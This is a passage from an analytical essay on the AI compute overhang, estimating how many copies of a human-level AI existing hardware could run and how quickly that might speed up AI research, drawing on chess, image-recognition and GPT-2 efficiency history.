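Model size cancels out, because a model with ten times as many parameters takes ten times as much compute both to train and to run. A reader made this point in a comment on *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, devrandom's essay on Llama 3.

devrandom's estimate of 1.2 million copies did not involve the training time. With 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives the same answer if the training run lasted about 11 days. This is a consistent figure. At 2,000 tokens a second, a chip running the 70-billion-parameter model does 2.8 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 14% of an H100's peak, and 24,000 chips working at 14% of their peak would need 11 days for the training.

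Few developers finish a leading model in 11 days, however, and the count falls in proportion to the length of the run:

| Length of training run | Copies the cluster can run afterwards |
|---|---|
| 11 days | 1.2 million |
| 30 days | 430,000 |
| 100 days | 130,000 |
| 1 year | 36,000 |

All four rows assume 15 trillion tokens of data and 40 tokens a second per copy. With the same data, a longer training run means the developer had fewer chips relative to the size of the model. On a fixed cluster, a larger model therefore takes longer to train, and the cluster can run fewer copies of it. Meta was also training a version with about 400 billion parameters. Training it on 24,000 chips with the same data would have taken 62 days, and the cluster could then have run 210,000 copies instead of 1.2 million.

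More data has the opposite effect, since it increases the compute needed for training but not for running a copy, and the biggest training runs use a lot of data. The largest training run of publicly known size, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. If it was spread over 100 days, the cluster averaged 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. At that rate, the cluster could run 2.9 million copies of a model that uses 250 billion parameters for each token, with each copy processing 40 tokens a second. The model's size is made up for this example, and doubling it would halve the number of copies.

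The formula can be rewritten for AI that does not work in tokens. If training uses as much computation as one copy would use in R years, and takes T years, the training hardware can run R/T copies. For Llama 3, R was about 36,000, and it is very large in most of deep learning. Carlsmith cites an image classifier that needed about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture and 10¹⁹ to train, as much as labelling a billion pictures. But R could be much smaller for other systems. Byrnes puts it at only about 20 for a human engineer, counting from birth. An AI with the same R that trained for a year would leave its developer with hardware for about 20 copies. The overhang would then consist of all the other hardware in the world, most of which the developer does not control.

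The formula 3D/(T × s) also assumes that chips are as efficient at running a model as at training it. They are usually less efficient at running it, especially when each copy has to keep a lot in memory.

### Long documents and long reasoning

A language model handles a request in two stages. It first reads the whole input, processing many tokens in parallel, and the speed of this stage is limited by how fast the chips can do arithmetic. It then writes its answer one token at a time, and the chips often spend most of this stage waiting for data from memory. Generating each new token requires stored data on every earlier one. This data is separate for each copy of the model and grows with the length of the text.

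Epoch AI worked out what this means for Kimi K2.6, an open model from China with a trillion parameters, of which it uses 32 billion for any one token. The chips were Nvidia's GB200s and GB300s, 3.4 million in all at the end of 2025 and about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Each request produced 1,000 tokens of output, and each user received at least 35 tokens a second. Counting one user as one copy gives these totals:

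| Input the model reads per request | Output tokens a second, all chips | Copies at 35 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million |

The rule of two operations per parameter would give about 7 billion copies. In the top row, reading explains most of the difference, because the model processes nine tokens in total for each one it writes, which alone lowers the estimate to about 800 million. With long inputs, the stored notes become the main constraint. The bottom row is probably the best guide to AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps and must keep track of what they have done. However, Epoch AI treated every request as a fresh start, and an agent that kept its notes between steps would not have to reread everything.

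Kimi K2.6 cannot do everything a human professional can, and the first AGI might well be larger. If each token took ten times as much computation, the bottom row would fall to 1.4 million copies, still using 40% of the hardware that existed a year ago. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, has started to measure this kind of capacity directly by replaying real coding-agent sessions to find how many agents a system can serve at once per megawatt of power.

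A speed of 35 or 40 tokens a second is also only a convention. It is roughly what users will tolerate, and much faster than anyone types. The overhang depends instead on how many tokens the AI needs to generate to do an hour of human work. Forethought pointed out that long reasoning increases this number, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that models' answers to benchmark questions were getting longer.

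Software companies' spending on AI gives a rough idea of how many tokens an engineer's work might take. Apple reportedly lets some of its engineers use up to $300 worth of tokens a day, which Epoch AI converts to about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. If that many tokens could replace an engineer for a day, rather than just help one, the GB200s and GB300s could do the work of about 20 million engineers at the middle input length, compared with the 170 million that the table suggests. If the AI needed a hundred times as many tokens, because it explored many approaches to each problem and discarded most of them, the number would be about 200,000.

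devrandom raised a related possibility. A team of weaker models might reach the level of an AGI before any single model does. Each AGI would then be a whole team, and a cluster that could run 1.2 million models would hold 12,000 teams of a hundred. The first human-level systems may quite plausibly look like this, since developers can try expensive ways of combining models as soon as each new model is ready, without waiting for a better one.

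### Chips that other people own or use

A developer can be most certain of the copies it can run on its own training cluster, because it already controls the chips. To run more, it has to compete for hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading laboratories together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest belonged to businesses that would have to give up other uses to free it. About half of Google's compute went to its cloud division, and in mid-2025 around half of Meta's was used to select posts and advertisements.

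Companies can rent chips on a large scale, even from rivals. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. That is at most about $50,000 a year for each H100-equivalent, counting only the chips in Colossus 1. In the middle case, this would rent enough computing power to run one human-level copy day and night. A company with a working AGI could pay that for a very large number of copies and still make a profit, at least until competition lowered the price of their work.

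Other demand for the chips is also growing. Epoch AI finds that the capacity to run a model of fixed size grows about 3.4 times a year, while the number of tokens people use has been growing about tenfold a year. The world's AI services were already processing around 5 billion tokens a second, including input. If these trends continue, few chips will be idle when an AGI arrives. The overhang as AI Impacts defines it would be no smaller, but to get the chips, the AGI's owners would have to publicly outbid hospitals, banks and software firms that had come to depend on the older models.

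### How quickly the count grows after the first day

Running each copy should become cheaper with practice. Epoch AI reports that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Better chips contribute a gain of 30% a year, so even the slowest rate leaves roughly a sevenfold yearly gain from other causes, such as smaller models that match the scores of larger ones. Cuts in profit margins may account for some of that gain.

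Better ways of serving the models also increase the number of copies that hardware can run. Rated computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, but Li found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold. Each unit of rated computing power could therefore run almost 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier.

Gains of this size could explain much of the gap between the high and low estimates of the computing power a copy needs. If an AGI needed 10¹⁷ FLOP/s on its first day and that requirement fell sevenfold each year, it would need about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s after three years. That is only three times Byrnes's bound, which was also for three-year-old software. This comparison may overstate the gains, because a small model that matches a larger one on a benchmark may do worse at tasks the benchmark leaves out, and an AGI has to be good at nearly everything.

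At these rates, with efficiency improving sevenfold and the amount of hardware growing 2.6-fold each year, the 800 copies in the table's low case would become about 15,000 after one year and 265,000 after two. If the first AGI needed too much computing power per copy to create much of an overhang, its makers and everyone else would therefore have a year or two to prepare for large numbers of copies, unless the copies sped up work on their own efficiency.

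## What a large number of copies could achieve

A million copies of a human-level AI would cause a sudden takeoff only if they could produce AI far beyond the human level within months. *Why early singularities are softer* treats more copies, faster copies and bigger versions all as more "effective intelligence", but each helps with different kinds of work.

More copies help when a job splits into parts that many workers can do at once, such as checking ten thousand files for bugs, while faster copies help when each step depends on the one before, as in a long proof. An owner can't trade number for speed at a constant rate, because a chip does the most total work when it generates text for hundreds of copies at once. Making each copy much faster usually lowers that total.

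A larger version might do things that no number of smaller ones could. Many economic models of research assume that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and treats research as a set of tasks that all have to get done. If AI can do a share *a* of them and humans do the rest, even unlimited copies can't raise output above (1 − *a*)^(−2.56) times the human level. That is about 6 times if AI can do half the tasks and about 360 times if it can do 90%. A true AGI would not face this limit, but the first candidates may not be able to do quite every task.

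Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would go six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. But if the AI is a neural network, a larger version needs a new training run, which takes about three months for a leading model according to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), while more copies could start work the same day.

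### The penalty for working in parallel

Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and have to wait for each other's results. Economists often represent this with a power below one:

research output per year ∝ N^λ, with λ between 0 and 1

where N is the number of equally good researchers. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers produce twice as much. Sandberg's guess that 10,000 people working for a year can't match 1,000 people working for ten years follows from any λ below 1, because ten times as many people then produce less than ten times as much per year. With λ at 0.5, they would do about three years' worth.

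This penalty doesn't apply to speed, at least in the formula. A researcher who thinks and works 100 times as fast does 100 years' work in a year, with the steps still in the right order. Suppose a laboratory replaces its 1,000 human researchers with equally good AIs. The table shows how much faster its research would go under two ways of dividing the same total amount of thinking.

| λ | A million copies at human speed | 10,000 copies at 100 times human speed |
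|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8 times | 200 times |
| 0.5 | 32 times | 320 times |
| 0.7 | 130 times | 500 times |
| 1 | 1,000 times | 1,000 times |

The right-hand column overstates what the copies could achieve, because it assumes that experiments speed up as much as thinking does. If a tenth of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, researchers who think 100 times as fast will finish it only about nine times as fast.

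The formula may also overestimate what very large numbers of copies could achieve, since it implies that another million always adds something. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* proposes that research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the workers or the "parallelization technology" needed to divide up their work and combine the results. Its example is a robot factory that needs several rounds of improvement. Without a tool like an accurate simulator of the production line, which would allow tests in parallel, adding engineers cannot eliminate the time those rounds take. If so, extra copies would add nothing beyond some point until someone built better tools. Software laboratories already have some of these tools, such as automatic tests that let thousands of programmers change the same program.

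### A million copies of one mind

Copies of an AI should avoid some of the problems of a large human organisation. They have identical parameters, so they start with the same knowledge and need no training to understand each other's work. When one copy learns something useful, the developer can train it into the parameters and give the updated parameters to every copy. Until then, what a copy of a language model has learned on the job exists only in its own record of the work, and the other copies have to read about it.

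The copies may also have fewer conflicts of interest. Shulman made this argument about whole brain emulations, programs that reproduce the workings of a particular scanned brain. All copies of a saved emulation start with the same motives and loyalties, which its owner can test exhaustively beforehand. Their values might drift apart with experience, but the copies could agree in advance to be deleted after a limited time.

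Copies also share their blind spots. Suppose ten people review a program and each has an even chance of missing a certain bug. If their mistakes are independent, all ten will miss it about once in a thousand times. Ten copies with the same misunderstanding will miss it every time. Similarly, a million copies of one researcher may all work on variations of that researcher's favourite approach. Giving them different instructions would add some variety, but it can't produce an idea that none of them is able to have. A developer could run several different models instead, but they would be somewhat harder to coordinate.

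The copies' shared blind spots matter least when a computer can score their results. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that AI models generally beat humans at optimization problems, even when the humans have between 8 and 40 hours, but usually fail at complex debugging. A laboratory could have a million copies attempt an optimization problem and keep the answer that scored best. Even then, the gains from adding copies are modest. If the quality of the attempts follows a bell curve, the best of a thousand will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average and the best of a million about 4.9, so improving the average attempt by 1.7 standard deviations would help as much as going from a thousand attempts to a million.

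The evidence on judgement is thinner. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test by Anthropic in which the company's Claude Mythos Preview model made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for its 2025 models. The test measured how good one copy is, so it is little help in estimating λ for a million copies.

### If insights are rare, why would copies find them?

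Shulman and Sandberg's argument seems to require the number of researchers to matter very little before the discovery and a great deal after it. They explain the late arrival of the software by saying that insights are rare and don't come much faster with more researchers. If that is true, λ is close to zero, and a million copied researchers should be nearly as stuck as the humans were. With λ at 0.1, a thousand times as many researchers would only double the rate of progress.

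One reply is that the copies could be fast as well as numerous. If insights come from long chains of thought, a mind working 100 times as fast could do a decade of thinking in about five weeks. But Sandberg also blamed the need to do experiments one after another. Speed therefore helps much less if the missing insights depend on experiments than if they are theoretical.

A better reply, I think, is unavailable to anyone who expects every later step to be as hard as the first.

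Discovering the algorithm for general AI may open up a new supply of easier problems. Tadepalli notes that AI research has already used up simple gains such as removing duplicated text from the training data. A new kind of AI would offer simple gains that nobody had yet looked for and that ordinary engineers, or copies of them, could find. Its owners could also use the spare hardware to build a larger version, which might need no new insight.

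The copies could also do things other than research, such as writing software, running businesses or breaking into computers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper, predicts that abundant AI labour will speed up mathematics and computer science more than particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. Four million copies, the middle count above, would add only about 0.1% to the world's workforce, but they would make much more difference in a small field. Forethought estimates that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people work on AI software, so the copies would outnumber them at least four to one. Copies that did only ordinary work might disrupt the economy within months, but that disruption would not count as a takeoff.

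The original argument therefore needs the extra assumption that the missing idea makes further progress easier. If AI research keeps needing equally rare ideas, a late discovery does not lead to a sudden takeoff.

### Copies and experiments need the same chips

In the middle case, a developer with 4 million H100-equivalents could run 4 million copies, but would then have no chips left to test the copies' ideas. If it set aside half the chips for experiments, it could run 2 million copies, with one experimental chip for each. Two thousand human researchers sharing the same 2 million experimental chips would have a thousand each.

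AI companies have already begun to face this choice. Cunningham and colleagues write that OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must therefore have started below 1%, and Cunningham and colleagues think OpenAI's spending on this use is probably still low compared with its spending on staff and experiments.

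How much this competition matters depends on whether better thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, enough of one input can replace the other. If it is below 1, the scarcer input eventually sets a ceiling. Let L be the amount of research labour and K the compute for experiments, both set at 1 today. In the version that Forethought examines, the pace of software progress is

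(½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The table keeps K at 1 and leaves out the parallel-work penalty, which would lower the figures further.

| σ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 5 times | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| 1 | 32 times | no limit |

Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in the wider economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87. Forethought thinks the figure for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1, because even a tenfold limit on the gain from unlimited labour seems implausibly low. With unlimited expert labour, a laboratory could design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop each as soon as the result was clear. A washing-machine factory has fewer ways to save on machinery. The economic estimates also describe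 the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster, and come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek split their spending between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. That gives a σ of 2.58, so labour and compute would be good substitutes. But researchers may need experiments close in size to their company's largest models, and those became more expensive as the models grew. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size instead of raw compute, σ was about zero, meaning that extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

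The study can't settle which is right, because it has only 27 yearly observations and assumes that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Forethought has a good argument against the pessimistic version, though. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithms have kept improving. OpenAI also predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But small experiments are less informative about algorithms whose benefits appear mainly at large scale, which earlier estimates mostly ignored, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

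### Software that improves itself on fixed hardware

As algorithms improve, the same chips can run more copies, and those copies can improve the algorithms further. Forethought illustrates this with a single AGI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two AGIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take two months, three months and four and a half months, so progress slows. If the second doubling instead takes three papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the first three doublings take two months, one and a half months and just over one month. In this second case, the model's efficiency would become infinite after eight months, though physical limits would stop the growth sooner.

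Software progress slows down if each doubling needs more than twice as much research as the last, and speeds up if it needs less. Forethought expresses this as r, the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles, so progress speeds up when r is above 1. Past estimates of r include 0.8 for computer chess, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic problem. Forethought's overall guess for AI was between 1 and 4, which it lowered to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had growing amounts of computing power for their experiments. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) puts the median for r at 1.2 and the chance that progress would at first accelerate at about 60%.

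The philosopher David Thorstad is much more sceptical. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold, and only a huge increase in labour and capital kept Moore's law going. But falling productivity is compatible with an r well above 1. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times in those years, while research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, so r was about 5. Thorstad's more damaging point is that fast growth often stops. One famous model of human population growth predicted an infinite population by 2026, but growth slowed instead.

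Two studies from 2026 place AI close to the dividing line or below it. Tadepalli estimates r for efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52, and progress accelerates without limit in 49% of the simulations. Most of the uncertainty Tadepalli could trace comes from how fast efficiency has been improving. Progress accelerates without limit in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth, and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so the true odds of such acceleration could be lower.

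Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research effort by at least 15%. The score rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported that a later model made them four times as productive, which would be about 9% a point, though they probably overestimated the gain. But the figure seems to be rising, and it is for AI that helps human researchers. An AGI that could replace them might raise research effort much more.

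A hardware overhang has little direct effect on r, but it affects how fast progress is when the loop begins, and a fast start can matter even if progress then slows down. In Forethought's example, r is 0.7 and software first doubles after a month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so software improves about 30-fold in ten months. By Davidson and colleagues' rule of thumb, a thousandfold increase in effective compute produces one step like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so this would be about half a step. If a larger overhang made the start ten times as fast, the first doubling would take three days and the same ten months would bring about 12 doublings, a 4,000-fold improvement, even with r still below 1.

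Such a fast start would be hard to achieve because no laboratory can train a leading model in three days. Forethought suggests using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for example, could cut training time to a third and still leave a tenfold gain for training a more powerful model. Until training runs became very short, the quickest improvements would have to come from changes that need little or no retraining, such as better instructions, tools and ways of organising the copies.

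## What later algorithms can do on older hardware

For narrower tasks, such as playing chess or recognizing images, researchers can run modern software on an old machine, or on a new one slowed down to match, and work out the earliest date at which it would have succeeded. Nobody can yet do this to find out how long hardware has been good enough for general AI, because the software does not exist.

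### A 2016 chess program on a 1990s computer

In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. It had 30 processors and 480 chips designed only for chess. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke used Stockfish 8, a free chess program from 2016, to test how small a computer could have played as well as Deep Blue with better software.

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and it plays better when it can examine more positions before moving. Hippke could therefore imitate an old computer by limiting the number of positions the program examined. Chess strength is measured in Elo points. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about three-quarters of the available points in games between them. Kasparov's rating was about 2,850.

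Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, described the procedure in detail. Stockfish 8 had a published rating of 3,302 on a processor from the mid-2000s, where it could examine about 17.5 million positions per move. Hippke played this version against one with half the thinking time, then that one against a version with a quarter, and so on, with 100 to 1,000 games at each step. Adding up the differences gives a rating for each speed:

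| Positions examined per move | Rating | Points lost since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | |
| 4.4 million | 3,268 | 34 |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 | 63 |
| 273,000 | 3,030 | 175 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 | 228 |
| 17,000 | 2,439 | 363 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 536 |

Hippke then worked out when home computers became fast enough for each row. The 2020 version used millions of instructions per second (MIPS), a general measure of processor speed. Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level at 68 MIPS, and a 100 MHz Intel 486 from 1994 ran at 70. An ordinary computer could therefore have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did.

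For the 2021 version, Hippke used measurements of Stockfish's own speed on old processors costing less than $1,000, which should be more reliable. This moved the date to 1997. The chess programs people ran on home computers did not reach that level until about 2006, so the software was roughly ten years behind the hardware.

The dating is the least certain part, and ten years may be too low. Championship games allow about three minutes per move. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 ran Stockfish 8 at 6,200 positions a second, so it could have examined 1.1 million in that time, enough for a rating of about 3,200. On these figures, the 1997 date is right only if the computer has a few seconds per move. Playing a program against slower copies of itself also tends to exaggerate rating differences, which would make the slower copies look too weak. On the other hand, Hippke warned that matching speeds to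 years before 2000 could be wrong by a factor of a few, and ratings from games between programs may not match ratings from games between people.

### Why the curve flattens

In the table, Stockfish loses only 34 points from the first fourfold cut in computing power but 536 from the last. This is partly because the number of possible positions multiplies with every move of look-ahead. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, cites an estimate that a computer must be six times faster to look one level deeper. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) similarly found that exponential growth in computing power produced only linear improvement in fields as different as Go and weather prediction.

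This explains why each doubling adds only a fixed amount of depth. The gain in rating shrinks even faster, presumably because a deeper search changes the chosen move less often and very strong programs draw most of their games. Tuning may also matter. Hippke explained in the comments that Stockfish's developers test changes in very fast games, some only 30 seconds long, so they may have optimized it for fairly small searches. Houdini 3, another leading program, kept gaining at least 70 points per doubling up to about 4 million positions a move, while Stockfish 8 fell below that rate at about 1 million.

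No algorithm can do much with a very slow machine. Hippke found that the gap between old and new chess software narrowed on computers from the 386 era, and guessed that better software would never reduce the required computing power by more than a factor of a thousand.

Neural networks do worse on old machines. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network to judge positions, needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000. The network requires a lot of arithmetic for every position, and an old processor has to do most of it one step at a time. Some networks would not fit in an old computer's memory.

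A reader who works with Go programs pointed out that trained networks can need very little computing power. KataGo, a Go program, reached a strong amateur rank on a single processor core while examining almost nothing beyond the current position, and older programs could not match it even on large clusters. But nobody could have trained the network on the old machines. As with language models, hardware far too weak to train a program may still be able to run many copies of it.

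### An old program on a new computer

Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, asked for tests of new programs on old computers and of old programs on new ones. Newer programs may be better at every speed, or they may only be better at using faster machines. Comparing old and new programs on the old computer measures the first kind of improvement, while comparing them on the new computer measures both together.

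Hippke tried this with Rebel 6, a leading program from the 1990s, but it lost all 1,000 games against a recent Stockfish. Based on their published ratings, Rebel on its original hardware would be expected to draw about one game in 2,200. Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) also compared two more evenly matched programs, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much computing power to match the newer one. Home processors had become only eight times faster in those years, and Hippke attributed 50–70% of the improvement in ratings to software. However, these were all fast games, and Stockfish 13 includes a small neural network, so some of its advantage came from computing power used in training.

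Christiano later compared Stockfish 8 with Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer championship. Stockfish could have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the computing power, so a computer that could run one copy of Fritz at championship level in 1995 could have run about 50 equally good copies of Stockfish. Modern hardware would have given a larger gain, a factor of well over 1,000. But better algorithms help more than hardware in reaching the standard of 2015, because the old programs improve so little with extra hardware that they can hardly reach it at all.

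### Ten years behind, without a jump

If someone had brought Stockfish 8 back to 1997, home computers would have immediately become better at chess. In practice, programmers found the improvements one at a time and used each as soon as it worked. Grace found that chess programs gained about 50 points a year over four decades, and that about half of the gain probably came from hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no year between 1984 and 2018 in which the best program improved by as much as ten years of normal progress. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled four years of normal progress, and part of it came from the rating organization's switch to faster computers.

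Grace studied five other areas and found that software had typically contributed from half as much to about as much progress as hardware. Go programs improved by about one handicap stone a year. The largest number factored grew by 5.5 digits a year. Programs for mixed integer programming, a type of planning problem, doubled in speed every year even on the same hardware. Most progress was fairly smooth over periods of several years.

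Progress on individual problems can be much faster than the average. One logic problem in Grace's data took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, while another remained unsolved within the time limit throughout. Grace also warned that people tend to report the problems on which progress has been fastest. The 43,000-fold software improvement in production planning, which the LessWrong wiki uses to illustrate overhangs, comes from one such report. In competitions for logic programs, where the organizers chose the tests beforehand, performance improved by only 5–15% a year.

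Chess may understate how suddenly algorithms can improve. A commenter under Christiano's question objected that researchers choose chess because it has a long and consistent record, and that choosing this way favours problems with slow, steady progress. In other fields, a single paper has sometimes made an impossible calculation easy. The chess record is therefore weak evidence that general AI will arrive gradually, though it is good evidence that software can be ten years behind hardware without causing a jump.

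### Recognizing images with less computing

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured software progress in image recognition by counting the arithmetic operations needed to train later networks to the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the boom in deep learning. AlexNet's five best guesses included the correct label for 79.1% of test photographs.

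By 2019, the best network, EfficientNet, needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. Over the seven years between the two networks, Moore's law would have improved hardware about 11-fold. Among the networks in between, GoogLeNet used 4.3 times less computation than AlexNet, MobileNet 11 times less, and two versions of ShuffleNet 21 and 25 times less. GoogLeNet needed 11 times fewer passes through the training images, but each pass took more than twice as much computation.

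The factor depends on choices in the experiment. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and counting only those 62 would lower the result from 44 to 30. Hernandez and Brown also changed how quickly the newer networks adjusted their parameters during training, which often made them look two to four times more efficient.

Later algorithms also reduced the computation needed to run a trained network. Five years after AlexNet, a version of ShuffleNet could label a picture equally well with one-eighteenth of the computation, so a machine that ran one copy of AlexNet could have run 18 copies of ShuffleNet.

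Hernandez and Brown thought they had underestimated progress because they could only measure improvements made after AlexNet. Matching AlexNet with earlier methods might have taken an enormous amount of computing. They give a similar example from Go, where simply enlarging an earlier game-playing network might have needed more than 1,000 times as much computation to match AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players. If general AI depends on a discovery like that, the largest gain in efficiency would come just before the first success, and measurements that start from that success would miss it.

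### A digit reader from 1989

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network with about 10,000 parameters to read handwritten digits, which took three days on a workstation. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tried to improve the network using what researchers had learned since. He trained the original network on his laptop in 90 seconds, about 3,000 times faster.

The original pictures appear to be lost, so Karpathy used similar ones from a later collection. The rebuilt network misread 82 of 2,007 test digits. Karpathy then added modern techniques in turn. A different way of scoring errors during training helped the network fit its training pictures but raised the test errors slightly, to 87. A newer training procedure lowered them to 72, and shifting the pictures by a pixel to create extra examples lowered them to 43. Finally, switching off random parts of the network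 during training and using simpler artificial neurons lowered them to 32.

Someone who took this knowledge back to 1989 could have removed about 60% of the errors without making the finished network slower, though training would have taken nearly 12 days instead of three. After that, Karpathy was running out of ideas that worked. Collecting about seven times as many training pictures would have lowered the errors further, to 24. In this case, the old hardware soon limited what better software could do, because many of the best-known inventions of the next 33 years only help much larger networks, which would have needed a better computer.

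### Training GPT-2 for $73

OpenAI's language model GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Training took a week on 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices, at $8 an hour each. Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (2026) describes how a small program called nanochat could train a model with a slightly higher average score on 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. This took about three hours on eight H100 GPUs and cost $73. The cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or by 60% a year. By March 2026 the record training time had fallen to 1.65 hours, according to Apidog's *Train your own ChatGPT*.

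Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, suggested how the factor of 600 might divide up:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Tuning the program to the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |

Only the first number, the 30% yearly improvement in computing per dollar, comes from a separate measurement. Byrnes chose the others to be plausible and to bring the product to 600, and said that he had no experience of training language models and had not checked the details. The last three factors multiply to 100, so software and data together saved about as much as 18 years of hardware progress at 30% a year.

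The data factor is large because GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of pages chosen for their educational value. Training on such pages particularly helps with tests of knowledge and reasoning. The improvement might be much smaller on a different measure, such as how well the model predicts ordinary text.

In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach (2026) independently analyzed the cost reduction in an earlier rerun of GPT-2, which Karpathy completed in 2024 for $672. Gundlach attributed a factor of about 10 to hardware, 3 to better data and better use of it, and a little over 2 to everything else. The hardware figure compares the H100's 8-bit speed with the TPU's 16-bit speed. Comparing both at 16 bits would reduce that figure to between 5 and 6, close to Byrnes's estimate, and leave more for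 software. Gundlach warned that the prices and the guesses about GPT-2's training could each be wrong by a factor of four.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, measures the effect of algorithms alone more cleanly. Competitors use the same data and eight H100s to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as they can. According to *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT*, 36 people submitted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, reducing the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. Gundlach found that nearly all of the speedup came from doing less arithmetic rather than using the chips more efficiently.

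That is more than Byrnes allowed for algorithms and tuning together, but a trick that wins the speedrun may not help elsewhere. Karpathy took most of nanochat's improvements from the speedrun, but found that some of the speedrun's tricks didn't work in nanochat. Byrnes also relied on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which tested individual techniques on small models and found modest gains. By contrast, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated that the computation needed to match existing models fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year from 2023 to 2025. That estimate includes the later stages of training, which the GPT-2 comparison leaves out.

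Byrnes is interested in these numbers because of an older disagreement about takeoff. One side thinks that once researchers know what they are trying to build, they soon get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. The other expects a long series of improvements that take thousands of person-years to find and together reduce the computing power needed by a factor of hundreds or more. If the first side is right, a new kind of AI could need little computing power to run soon after it first works, and a small overhang could quickly become a large one.

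Byrnes thinks the history of language models weakly favours the first side. Chess seems to favour the second, since programmers were still finding large improvements after half a century. But part of that progress came from adapting programs to faster computers, which the first side would also expect.

### Could anyone have written the software earlier?

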